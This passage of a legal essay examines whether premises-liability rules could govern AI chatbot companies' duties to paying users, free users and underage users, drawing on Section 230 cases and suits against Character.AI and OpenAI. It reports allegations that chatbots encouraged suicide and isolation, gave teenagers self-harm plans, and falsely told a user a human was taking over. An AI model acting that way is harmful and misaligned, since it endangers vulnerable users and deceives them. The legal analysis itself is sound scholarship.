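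Knowledge is less straightforward than control. A deployer usually knows more than its users, because it has test results and complaints from many of them. But a competent carpenter can understand a staircase completely, and no one understands a large AI model that well. Ramakrishnan describes the risks of the most advanced models as novel and poorly understood, and observes that society relies heavily on developers to discover them. He warns that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from looking, or from disclosing what they find.

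If the rule from the Houston staircase case applied to free users of a chatbot, a company would be better off not testing the chatbot. If any of the land rules is useful here, it is the occupier's duty to invitees to inspect the premises.

### Who writes the categories

An occupier decides whom to let in, but a court can usually infer the scope of that permission from an open door, a counter or a sign marked "private". An AI company sets out what it permits in terms of service, which it drafts alone and can change. Woods (2018) points out in *A proposal for harm reduction in social media* that the operator of an online service also writes the software, which permits some behaviour, prevents some and nudges users towards the rest.

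If a breach of the terms turned a user into a trespasser, a company could reduce its own duty by writing stricter terms. Christie's worry about the landowner with a dramatic enough sign applies even more strongly to terms, which are easy to lengthen and which many users never read. A court could look beyond the written terms to what the company tolerated in practice, but that would risk reviving the fictitious licences that Lord Reid criticised.

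A user's purpose is also hard to determine. Thomas Whelan's status changed only when he walked from the counter to the storeroom. A chatbot user can ask for help with a job application, then for sympathy, then for something the terms forbid, within a few minutes and without moving to a different place. Some of the people an AI system may harm never use it, so classifying users leaves them out.

### American courts reject "virtual premises"

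Claimants tried to treat online services as places well before chatbots became common. In *Doe v. MySpace, Inc.* (W.D. Tex. 2007), the claimants were a girl, whom the court called Julie Doe, and her mother. Julie had joined MySpace, a free social network, at 13 by claiming to be 18. The complaint alleged that a 19-year-old man contacted her through the site when she was 14 and sexually assaulted her when they met about five weeks later. Her lawyers relied on Texas cases that require owners of premises to protect people from foreseeable crimes there, and said MySpace knew that its users had assaulted minors before.

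Judge Sparks declined to extend those cases to the internet, particularly to a service that charged its users nothing. He noted that the claimants had found no authority for treating a website as "virtual premises", and thought that a duty to check every applicant's age would halt MySpace's business. The assault had happened offline, and nobody alleged that MySpace controlled the place. He found more help in a Seventh Circuit decision where the court had compared web hosts with postal and telephone companies, which need not find out what their customers send or say.

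The remark about price is the weakest part of this reasoning. A public park is free, yet most American courts accept that its visitors can be invitees. The location of the assault is a better reason, because even the owner of a real café would probably not be liable if two customers met there and one attacked the other elsewhere weeks later.

The judge didn't need to decide any of this. *Doe v. MySpace* (2007), a *Harvard Law Review* comment, points out that he had already held that a federal statute, Section 230, barred the negligence claims. The following year the Fifth Circuit also held that the statute protected the company, according to the entry *Doe v. MySpace, Inc* in WILMap, a database of internet liability cases.

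A California case raised the same argument on facts less favourable to the website. Wesley Greer, who was 29 and had relapsed after five rehabilitation programmes, joined an anonymous social network called Experience Project in August 2015. He bought tokens that let him post questions, and asked where he could find heroin in Jacksonville. The site emailed him when someone answered. He bought what he thought was heroin from a dealer he had found through the site, and died of fentanyl poisoning. His mother, Kristanalea Dyroff, alleged that the site's algorithms analysed posts to infer users' intentions and emotional state, then steered users towards groups such as the one he had used. She also alleged that police had arrested the dealer twice that year over sales made through the site.

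Dyroff compared the site to a bar or an amusement park, whose owner must protect invitees from other people's foreseeable wrongdoing. The Northern District of California rejected the comparison in *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc.* Section 230 barred her separate premises liability claim, but not her claim that the site's owner should have warned her son, so the court had to decide whether the owner owed him a duty. It held that the owner did not, because otherwise every social network would take on a duty whenever its algorithm connected two members, and would probably respond with a vague warning to everybody. The court also thought that danger may be more apparent in a physical place than on a social network. That is doubtful when the operator allegedly analysed every post, since no bar owner could analyse every conversation.

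The court also held that superior knowledge does not create a duty to warn unless the other person depends or relies on the defendant. It contrasted Greer with a tenant whose landlord knew about earlier rapes at the apartment complex and had police drawings of the suspect, yet assured her that guards patrolled it at all times. Dyroff had alleged nothing similar. The distinction might help some AI users, since a chatbot that answers medical questions confidently gives people a reason to rely on it that a message board does not.

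In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court temporarily barred a competitor from scanning eBay's auction listings and likened the scanning to trespass on land. The *Dyroff* court accepted that result but thought it had no bearing on what a site owes its users. A company may therefore have a landowner's right to keep people out without owing its users an occupier's duties.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision in 2019 in *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group*. It reasoned that the site's recommendations and email notifications worked the same way for every group, so they had not made Greer's position worse. It also reasoned that no website could function if such neutral tools created a duty of care. The internet law scholar Goldman, in *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit*, reads this as an emphatic rejection of any general duty of care online.

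### Britain adopts the duty without the categories

The comparison had more success in Britain. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former government adviser, proposed in 2018 that social networks should owe their users a statutory duty of care. Woods described the networks as public or quasi-public spaces and named the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 as a possible model, because whoever controls a space must meet basic standards of safety. Their full report, *Online harm reduction* (2019), argued that everything that happens on a network results from the company's decisions about its terms, its software and the resources it devotes to enforcement.

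The proposal quoted the 1957 Act but was modelled on another statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which a regulator supervises employers. A regulator would likewise require social media companies to measure harm and reduce it. An injured individual could not sue for breach of the duty, although occupiers' liability exists to give injured people that right. The proposal also covered people who do not use the service, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her there. Companies would have to keep users free from harm so far as was reasonably practicable, but would owe non-users only enough care to prevent them from being "appreciably harmed".

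In *Take care with that social media duty of care*, the internet lawyer Graham Smith (2018) objected that the comparison with physical premises did not support so wide a duty. He pointed out that occupiers are liable for personal injury and damage to property, whereas Woods and Perrin wanted to include emotional and economic harm and even harm to democracy. Occupiers also have only a limited duty to protect visitors from each other. A football club was liable to a policeman after fans broke lumps of concrete off its dilapidated terraces and threw them, but the same thing had happened at the ground less than four months earlier. A club where one guest stabbed two others was not liable, because nothing had suggested he was about to turn violent. A theme park has no duty to monitor what its visitors say to one another.

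Woods and Perrin wanted a statute because they accepted that the common law was too narrow for their purpose. The government agreed, and its 2019 White Paper on online harms included elements of their work, according to the University of Essex's *Social media reforms receive conditional welcome from our internet law expert* (2019). The Carnegie UK Trust, which published the proposal, says the duty of care remained at the core of the bill that followed, which became the Online Safety Act 2023.

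Unlike the old land rules, neither the proposal nor the 1957 Act set different levels of care for different people. Britain thus took from those rules the idea that controlling a place creates responsibility for it, but not the idea that a paying customer deserves more care than a guest.

### A rotten stair or a moving tractor

In all these disputes, one person had harmed another through the service. A chatbot can do harm with no other user involved, because its words come from the company's own system. That removes much of Smith's objection that making a network responsible for its users' words was like confusing the sparks from a locomotive with the passengers' conversation. A model's output is much closer to the sparks. The difference also weakens the comparison with *Dyroff*, where the Ninth Circuit distinguished between making someone's position worse, which gives rise to an ordinary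 duty of care, and merely failing to help. A chatbot that tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a drug has done more than fail to help.

An AI service's output could be treated as a condition of the premises or as an activity on them. The choice affects how much the land categories matter, because the narrower duty owed to guests under § 342 covers only conditions, not activities such as driving a tractor.

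A model's tendency to give dangerous answers is arguably a condition of the service, like rot under the paint of a step. It exists before the user arrives, and nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer. Inspection might reveal it, and the user triggers the harm by typing the wrong question, much as a visitor does by treading on the step.

However, a rotten stair is passive, while a hosted model runs a new computation for every request, on machines that the company is operating and could stop. A Munich court took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Techdirt's *Liability stories*, the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and the court temporarily barred Google from spreading the claims because it considered the summaries Google's own content rather than a list of other people's. The case concerned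 false statements, not physical injury, but it supports treating output as something the company does. Choi's view of negligence is compatible with this, since he thinks that a developer could not escape responsibility by calling its model unpredictable, because releasing a volatile system without proper controls would itself be careless.

A hosted service is therefore better described as an activity, which undermines the fourth step of the argument. An occupier owes customers and guests the same reasonable care when carrying on activities, so the distinction between them would rarely matter for what a chatbot says. Even a known trespasser is entitled to some care. Status would matter most for users whom the company neither permitted nor knew about, and land law offers little guidance on whether a company "knows" about someone whom only its software has detected. English courts would have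 less need to choose between the two descriptions, since the 1957 Act covers both the state of the premises and things done on them.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

An American AI company has two possible defences that a shopkeeper with a rotten stair does not. One is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a company that helped create or develop the information. In the leading Ninth Circuit case, a flat-sharing website lost its protection because it had required users to state their sex and sexual orientation by choosing from its own list of answers.

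When the statute applies, it works rather like the old trespasser rule, because the company wins without having to show that it was careful. Whether it applies to AI output depends on whether that output is the company's own information or someone else's. A company could argue that the model only rearranges what users and other writers have supplied. Choi reports substantial doubts about this argument, because the system itself generates the answer. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the protection "almost certainly" did not extend to AI-generated content, though no court had settled the matter.

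The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts three trial court decisions from the Northern District of California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that a platform kept its protection under the statute when it used generative AI to moderate users' posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), it held that using AI to enhance or rewrite advertisements might fall outside that protection. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that *Bouck* took the claimants' allegations as true and binds no other court. A company whose chatbot writes the whole answer seems to have a weaker claim to protection than one whose AI alters somebody else's advertisement.

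Section 230 also protects social networks less than it did when *MySpace* and *Dyroff* were decided. A California state court let negligence claims over young users' depression, self-harm and eating disorders proceed against social media companies, holding that neither federal immunity nor the First Amendment barred them. After a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google over harm to a young woman's mental health, Meta asked the judge in June 2026 to overturn the verdict under Section 230. It argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In August the Ninth Circuit ruled that the statute provides a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. Mike Masnick attacked the ruling in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* because he thinks the statute's main value lay in ending bad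 cases early.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may be the more durable defence, since it does not depend on who wrote the words. Character.AI, a chatbot company, argued that the Amendment barred every private tort claim in one of the first such suits. A commentator in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* adds that users have their own right to receive information, and cites the Supreme Court's 2011 decision striking down a ban on selling violent video games to children. Free speech protection is perhaps the closest thing in AI law to the landowner's freedom, except that the public shares it. English judges have similar concerns, although England has no First Amendment. Smith cites *Rhodes v OPO*, in which the UK Supreme Court allowed a man to publish a memoir of his childhood abuse despite a claim that reading it would harm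 his son.

American courts have not let the defence block every claim over AI output at the outset. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) let a claim over a child's use of a chatbot go ahead, and the case settled before a decision on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In July 2026 another judge refused to dismiss a suit against Google over false AI output, though she left several new legal questions open, according to Claims Journal (2026).

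The defence is also disputed in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

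## Paying customers and free users

If courts applied the land rules to AI services, a subscriber would resemble a shopper, who is an invitee. An invitee doesn't have to pay, and most free users would probably qualify too. If so, the company would owe them more than an occupier owes a dinner guest, whom the occupier need only warn about dangers it already knows of.

### Who would count as an invitee

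In most states, a visitor can become an invitee either by serving the occupier's business (the economic benefit test) or by coming to a place held open to the public (the public invitation test). A subscriber to a public chatbot passes both tests. A free user passes the public invitation test wherever anyone can sign up, and usually passes the economic benefit test too. Someone who browses in a shop and buys nothing is still a business visitor, because the shopkeeper hopes that some visitors will buy. A company with a free version also hopes that some users will upgrade, and it may train models on their conversations or sell advertising. Even in Michigan, which requires economic benefit, a free chatbot run for these reasons is a commercial venture, unlike a church's Bible study.

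OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, an early version that a company releases to learn how people use it. People who try a preview help the company find faults, so they benefit it economically even if they never pay. Whether they pass the public invitation test depends on who can join. A preview for a few selected testers is more like the Kinneys' Bible class, which was open to members of one church.

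If an invitee's protection rests on an implied assurance that the place is fit for visitors, a company that calls its service an experimental "preview" is trying to withdraw that assurance. The label should affect how much safety users can reasonably expect, but it shouldn't decide whether they count as invitees, because a company could keep the label for years on a service with millions of users.

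That leaves few licensees. One example would be someone who uses a chatbot that a friend runs at home as a hobby and gains nothing from sharing. The distinction between customers and guests would rarely reduce protection for users of commercial services.

### What an invitee's protection would require

The duty to inspect continues for as long as the premises are open. In *Ortega v. Kmart Corp.* (2001), a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk, and nobody knew how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court held that if the store had not inspected the area within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the milk had been there long enough for staff to have found it.

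For a company that deploys a chatbot, the equivalent would begin with testing before release, in conditions close to real use. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people over months of conversation. They say his last exchange with it lasted four hours (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). A company that tested its chatbot only with single questions could miss a danger that develops slowly.

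Once the company finds a danger, it must repair it or give an adequate warning. An AI model is harder to repair than a broken step. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that developers often cannot trace an answer to a particular piece of programming, which makes it difficult to say what a safer design would have been. But a company can reduce a danger without fully understanding its cause, by retraining the model, blocking some answers, ending certain conversations or withdrawing a feature. Shamblin's parents argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT stop conversations about self-harm and direct users to real help in a crisis.

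The company would have to keep monitoring after release, since each update may introduce new faults and users will find uses that nobody tested. It would have to investigate complaints and look for patterns in serious incidents. It would not have to read every conversation, because reasonable care takes account of cost and of users' interest in privacy.

A company that owed free users only the protection due to a licensee could skip the testing and monitoring and just warn them of hidden dangers it knew of or had reason to know of. In practice, the difference between this duty and the one owed to subscribers might be small. If both groups use the same model, the tests the company runs for subscribers will also reveal the dangers it must disclose to free users. The difference would be largest where free users get a different model the company has tested less.

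### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first major American ruling on a chatbot company's duty to its users involved a boy who had used both the free and paid versions. Sewell Setzer III was 14 in April 2023, when he began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. He later upgraded to the premium version, which cost $9.99 a month and offered exclusive content and faster replies. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*.

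Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of these claims proceed. The court decided only whether her allegations, if true, could support each claim.

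The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant has taken custody or control of the person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. Judge Conway instead relied on a broader Florida rule, under which a duty arises when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers and released it to the public anyway.

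The emphasis on public release resembles the public invitation test, but under the Florida rule the duty depends on the risk the defendant created, without first classifying the people at risk. Sewell therefore did not have to be a customer, or even an invitee, to be owed a duty.

The judge also held that the app was a product for some of Garcia's claims. This mattered because strict product liability does not require proof that the company was careless. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so the judge distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could pursue claims about the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She could also pursue Google, which she accused of supplying technology for the app and of knowing from its own research that the underlying model was dangerous. The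 judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and dropped Google's parent company from the case at Garcia's request.

Sewell's subscription played no part in the ruling on duty. It came up under unjust enrichment, where the issue was whether the defendants should give up benefits they had received from him. Garcia counted his personal data among those benefits, along with his fees. Character Technologies replied that he had received the premium features in return, but the judge would not decide so early in the case that access to the app was adequate compensation for his data.

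Her reasoning supports the view that free users can provide an economic benefit, but it does not support raising the standard of care for users who pay. If payment did raise the standard, Character Technologies would have owed Sewell more care from the day he upgraded, even though he had faced the same dangers from the app the day before.

No court of appeal reviewed these rulings, and no jury decided whether the company had been careless. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, Judge Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on terms that remain largely undisclosed. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had suggested that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope about the outcome of such suits.

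### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The largest group of similar claims is in California. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve suits from several counties under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, and the claimants in two of the suits opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage the cases and avoid inconsistent rulings, but it doesn't decide whether any claim is valid.

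By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Some claimants are relatives of people who died, while others are survivors. Two of the survivors sued in October and say that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them.

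The main claims are strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Shamblin's parents also accuse OpenAI of deliberately encouraging suicide. They claim unfair competition too, on the theory that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. The claimants who asked for coordination alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or adequate warnings. They objected to its memory for intimate details, its humanlike displays of empathy and its tendency to agree with users. None of these complaints depends on whether the user had a subscription.

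OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software-based service", not a product. If Judge Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims could fail, but the negligence claims could continue. No court appears to have ruled by the start of December on whether the complaints state valid claims. A federal judge had refused to dismiss or pause a related suit, but Courthouse News reports that the dispute was about overlap with the state proceedings, so the decision did not address duty.

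Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another San Francisco case, accuses the company of "negligent undertaking". Under § 323 of the Second Restatement, someone who undertakes to provide services that another person needs for protection must do so with reasonable care, whether they act "gratuitously or for consideration". The defendant is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the danger or if the injured person relied on its help. Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT told their son it was handing him over to a human when nobody was there to take over, which would fit this rule well. A free user could rely on that message as much as a subscriber could.

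None of these rulings made payment a condition of the duty of care or a reason to raise it. Judge Sparks came closest in the older MySpace case when he noted that the service was free, but that was only one of his reasons.

### When a subscriber loses money

Payment matters more when a user has lost money but has not been injured. In July 2026 a bridal designer sued OpenAI in *Craddock v. OpenAI* (Daily Journal, *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026). She had bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 to help with business strategy and documents. She says ChatGPT drafted incomplete or inconsistent confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers, and that this left her intellectual property exposed and harmed her business.

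Negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a leak from an underground storage site drove thousands of Los Angeles residents from their homes. Local businesses lost customers but suffered no property damage, and the court held that they could not recover their lost income in negligence. Courts limit such claims because financial losses from one careless act can spread almost without limit, and because people who deal with each other can divide these risks by contract. An occupier's duty to an invitee also focuses on physical safety. A shopkeeper's duty to keep the stairs safe for a customer does not by itself require him to provide her with reliable legal documents.

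Craddock therefore relies on OpenAI's promises and representations. She alleges that the company presented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant and "knew or should have known paying users would reasonably rely" on its output. Her claims include breach of contract, negligent and intentional misrepresentation, and violations of consumer protection law. What she paid for and what OpenAI told her she was buying are central to these claims, whereas Sewell's subscription was not central to the duty of care.

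Even here, the law doesn't always distinguish subscribers from free users. Section 552 of the Second Restatement allows some claims for financial loss caused by careless information. The defendant must have supplied false information to guide others in their business dealings, either in the course of its own business or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest. The claimant must have justifiably relied on the information. A subscription fee is good evidence of a financial interest, but the interest can be indirect. A free user who received the same faulty agreement might satisfy that part of the test, though she would find it harder to prove that OpenAI had promised her anything.

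Some of Craddock's own facts hurt her case. During a conversation that ran from midnight until 5 a.m., she questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness, then asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It produced what it described as a binding electronic signature, and she argues that OpenAI should be bound by the contracts. OpenAI can answer that no one authorised the chatbot to make contracts, and that asking for a signed promise of honesty shows she doubted the chatbot, which weakens her claim to have relied on its advice. She may also have suffered no measurable loss so far from the exposure of her designs.

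### Terms of service and accepted risks

A company might try to avoid all these claims by writing a waiver into its terms of service. The leading California case on such waivers is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl entered a university hospital in Los Angeles after signing a form that released the university from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment by two of the hospital's doctors. A jury found the release binding, but the California Supreme Court held it invalid because it affected the public interest.

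The court described the kind of transaction in which a waiver of negligence fails. It need not have every one of these characteristics:

- the business is of a type generally thought suitable for public regulation;
- it provides a service of great importance, often a practical necessity for some people;
- it offers the service to any member of the public, or to anyone who meets set standards;
- it has much greater bargaining power than its customers;
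- it uses a standard contract and doesn't let customers pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against its negligence;
- the customer or the customer's property comes under its control and is exposed to its carelessness.

A public chatbot easily fits the third and fourth descriptions. The fifth, the only one about price, does not help AI companies. A user who pays for Character.AI gets faster replies, but not a right to sue that free users lack. The company's best arguments would be about necessity and control. California courts have often upheld waivers for gyms and sports because nobody needs those services as a patient needs a hospital, and a chatbot used for entertainment looks more like a gym. A chatbot that people depend on for medical advice would be closer to Tunkl's hospital, although the company still wouldn't control users' bodies.

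Even a valid waiver has limits. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that a waiver for a recreational programme could not excuse gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. Under § 18 of the Third Restatement's volume on product liability, the seller of a new product also cannot use a waiver to defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service could therefore affect both whether strict liability applies and how much its terms protect it. Minors can usually withdraw from contracts, as Garcia sought to do on her son's behalf, and bystanders never agreed to the terms.

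Contract terms protect a company better against a claim like Craddock's, because courts are readier to let businesses limit liability for financial loss than for death or injury, although a company generally cannot exclude liability for its own fraud. Negligence law also gives users the least help in disputes over financial loss.

A company without a valid waiver can still argue that users know chatbots make mistakes and accept the risk, but the strength of that argument depends on what the user knew. A designer who reads that "AI can make mistakes" may realize she should check a contract, but a lonely user wouldn't learn from that notice that months of conversation could worsen suicidal thoughts. Robin Feldman, a law professor who spoke to the Daily Journal about Craddock's suit, expects courts to ask whether such warnings existed and whether they were sufficient. In Florida, someone who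 already knew of a danger cannot win a claim for failure to warn of it. Judge Conway let Garcia's claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known how dangerous it was.

Under California law, participants in an activity owe each other no duty to remove the risks inherent in it. The leading case, *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), arose from a game of touch football. A defendant must still not increase the risks beyond those inherent in the activity. If a court extended this rule to chatbots, occasional factual errors might count as inherent. A design that encourages emotional dependence would be much harder to defend as inherent, since a chatbot can answer questions without encouraging it.

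Both arguments are weaker in English law. Section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A consumer does not accept the risk merely by agreeing to such a term or knowing about it. Because the section also covers notices, a company cannot avoid it by arguing that a free user had no contract.

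## Children who get past an age limit

A child who enters a false date of birth to use a chatbot resembles a trespasser, because the company has offered its service only to people above a minimum age. Under land law, an occupier owes most trespassers very little care but may owe a trespassing child reasonable care.

### From railway turntables to § 339

The exception comes from accidents on railway turntables, rotating platforms used to turn locomotives around. Children rode them like merry-go-rounds. Henry Stout was six when he and some friends found an unlocked turntable at Blair, Nebraska. Two of his friends pushed it round, and it crushed his foot. In *Railroad Company v. Stout* (1873), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict in his favour. A lock would have cost the railway little, and an employee had already seen boys playing there.

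Two years later, Minnesota's supreme court reasoned that a company that leaves something so tempting within children's reach has in effect invited them. The rule's usual name, "attractive nuisance", reflects that idea. Taken literally, the theory could be harsh. In 1922 the US Supreme Court ruled against the parents of two boys who had died after swimming in poisoned water at a former chemical works, because the pool had not lured the boys onto the land. They probably couldn't have seen it until they were already trespassing.

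Section 339 of the Second Restatement doesn't require the danger to have lured the child. It makes an occupier liable if five conditions are all met:

- the occupier knows or has reason to know that children are likely to trespass in that place;
- the occupier knows or has reason to know of the dangerous condition, and should realise that it poses an unreasonable risk of death or serious bodily harm to them;
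- because of their youth, the children do not discover the condition or realise the risk;
- the usefulness of keeping the condition and the burden of removing the danger are slight compared with the risk;
- the occupier fails to take reasonable care to remove the danger or otherwise protect the children.

The Supreme Court of Ohio (2001) adopted the section after a five-year-old boy and his mother drowned in a neighbour's disused swimming pool. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 85Q* is a statute with nearly the same wording.

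The first Restatement protected only "young children", in a passage the California Supreme Court quoted in 1958. The 1965 version dropped "young". According to its commentary, most of the children who had won under the rule were twelve or younger, but a few were as old as sixteen or seventeen. The change matters here because many chatbot lawsuits concern teenagers.

### A chatbot with a minimum age

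Suppose a company's terms set a minimum age of 13 for a general chatbot, and the company asks for a date of birth but never checks it. A ten-year-old enters a false date. She talks to the chatbot for weeks about being unhappy, it encourages her to hurt herself, and she is seriously injured.

She could easily show that children were likely to be there. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites research finding that 20% of preteens, and 9% of eight- and nine-year-olds, use AI chatbots. It also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. She would not have to prove that the company knew about her in particular, or that children trespassed "constantly", as Eric Humphrey had to prove about people crossing the Glenns' farm.

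Proving that the company knew of the danger would be harder, because § 339 imposes no duty to inspect. She would need evidence such as complaints, test results or earlier incidents. The Florida complaint describes a test in which researchers posed as teenagers and ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning, then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. A company that had read such findings would struggle to deny that it had reason to know. The condition also requires a risk of death or serious bodily harm, which excludes much of what worries parents, such as emotional dependence, poorer reasoning and lost privacy.

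In 1959 the California Supreme Court held that the test is whether children fully understand a danger, not whether the condition is common. Courts often assume that children understand fire, deep water and heights, but few ten-year-olds have comparable experience of a machine that sounds like a friend. The company could reply that adults miss this danger too, as the suit over 23-year-old Zane Shamblin suggests, so a child's youth was not the reason she missed it. That reply has some force for a sixteen-year-old but less for a ten-year-old, who may not grasp what an adult knows in general terms, that a chatbot tends to agree with its user.

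Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on what counts as the dangerous condition. A court should look only at letting the chatbot encourage self-harm in someone who may be a child, which has no benefit. The railway, similarly, needed its turntable but had no need to leave it unlocked. If the dangerous condition were the whole chatbot, the benefits would be so large that her claim would fail. The burden of prevention is a more serious objection to her claim. Strict age checks reduce adults' privacy and shut out people without documents, and crude restrictions could stop a child from asking for help with abuse at home. The company could avoid some of these problems by applying the same safeguards to everyone on the most dangerous subjects.

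§ 339 does not require the company to keep out every child. Asking for a date of birth stops only the children who answer honestly. But if the company estimated users' ages, gave parents useful controls and tested how the chatbot responded to distressed children, it might have taken reasonable care even though this girl got through.

### When the danger is a conversation

The section covers "physical harm" caused by an "artificial condition upon the land", as quoted in *Crawford v Pacific Western*. Self-injury is physical harm, though the company could argue that the child's own act caused it. It is harder to treat a conversation as a "condition". A turntable is the same for every child and its owner can see that it is unlocked, whereas a conversation depends on what the child writes, so the danger may not appear until she has been typing for weeks.

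If a hosted chatbot counts as an activity, § 339 would not apply, and the girl would have to rely on the exceptions for constant and known trespassers. She could then have less protection because the machine was running. It would be odd for a railway to owe a child more care over a parked turntable than over one its staff were turning, and a court developing the common law would have good reason to avoid that result.

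Limiting what a chatbot may discuss also differs from fencing a swimming pool, because it can restrict what adults read and what older children may lawfully learn.

The reasoning behind the rule applies to chatbots better than its wording does. The parents in *Crawford* accepted that their son was a trespasser when he entered a fenced area, but argued that the landowner still owed him reasonable care. The House of Lords was similarly sympathetic to the boy on the electrified line in *Herrington*. Children can't be expected to weigh a prohibition as adults do, so an occupier who knows that they ignore it has to do more than prohibit entry. A minimum age in a chatbot's terms of service is a prohibition of this kind, and few children read the terms.

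### Age ratings and promises of safety

It isn't always clear that a child lacks permission to use a service. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that people can use it without an account, before they see any terms. A child who does so hasn't lied about her age. The attorney general also alleges that paying users must state their age but nobody verifies it, and that OpenAI actually knows that children under 13 use the service.

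In its negligence claim, which doesn't classify users, Florida alleges that OpenAI voluntarily assumed a duty of care as a condition of offering ChatGPT in the state. Florida also claims fraudulent misrepresentation, alleging that OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is false. It adds that the parental controls introduced in September 2025 work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. OpenAI disputes the allegations. It points to age-detection tools, default protections for users it cannot identify, and oversight features for parents, according to Top Class Actions (2026).

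Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings helped give a false impression of safety, and they also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

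Unlike an age limit, an age rating tells parents that an app is suitable for children above a certain age. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, so a 12+ rating appears to be an invitation to 12-year-olds, whom the terms exclude. A company that has told parents that its app is suitable for their child has a weak argument that the child is a trespasser. The states don't need to settle the child's status, because their deception claims concern whether OpenAI misled the public. A court could order penalties without deciding what care the company owed to any particular child.

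### The death of Mathias Habib

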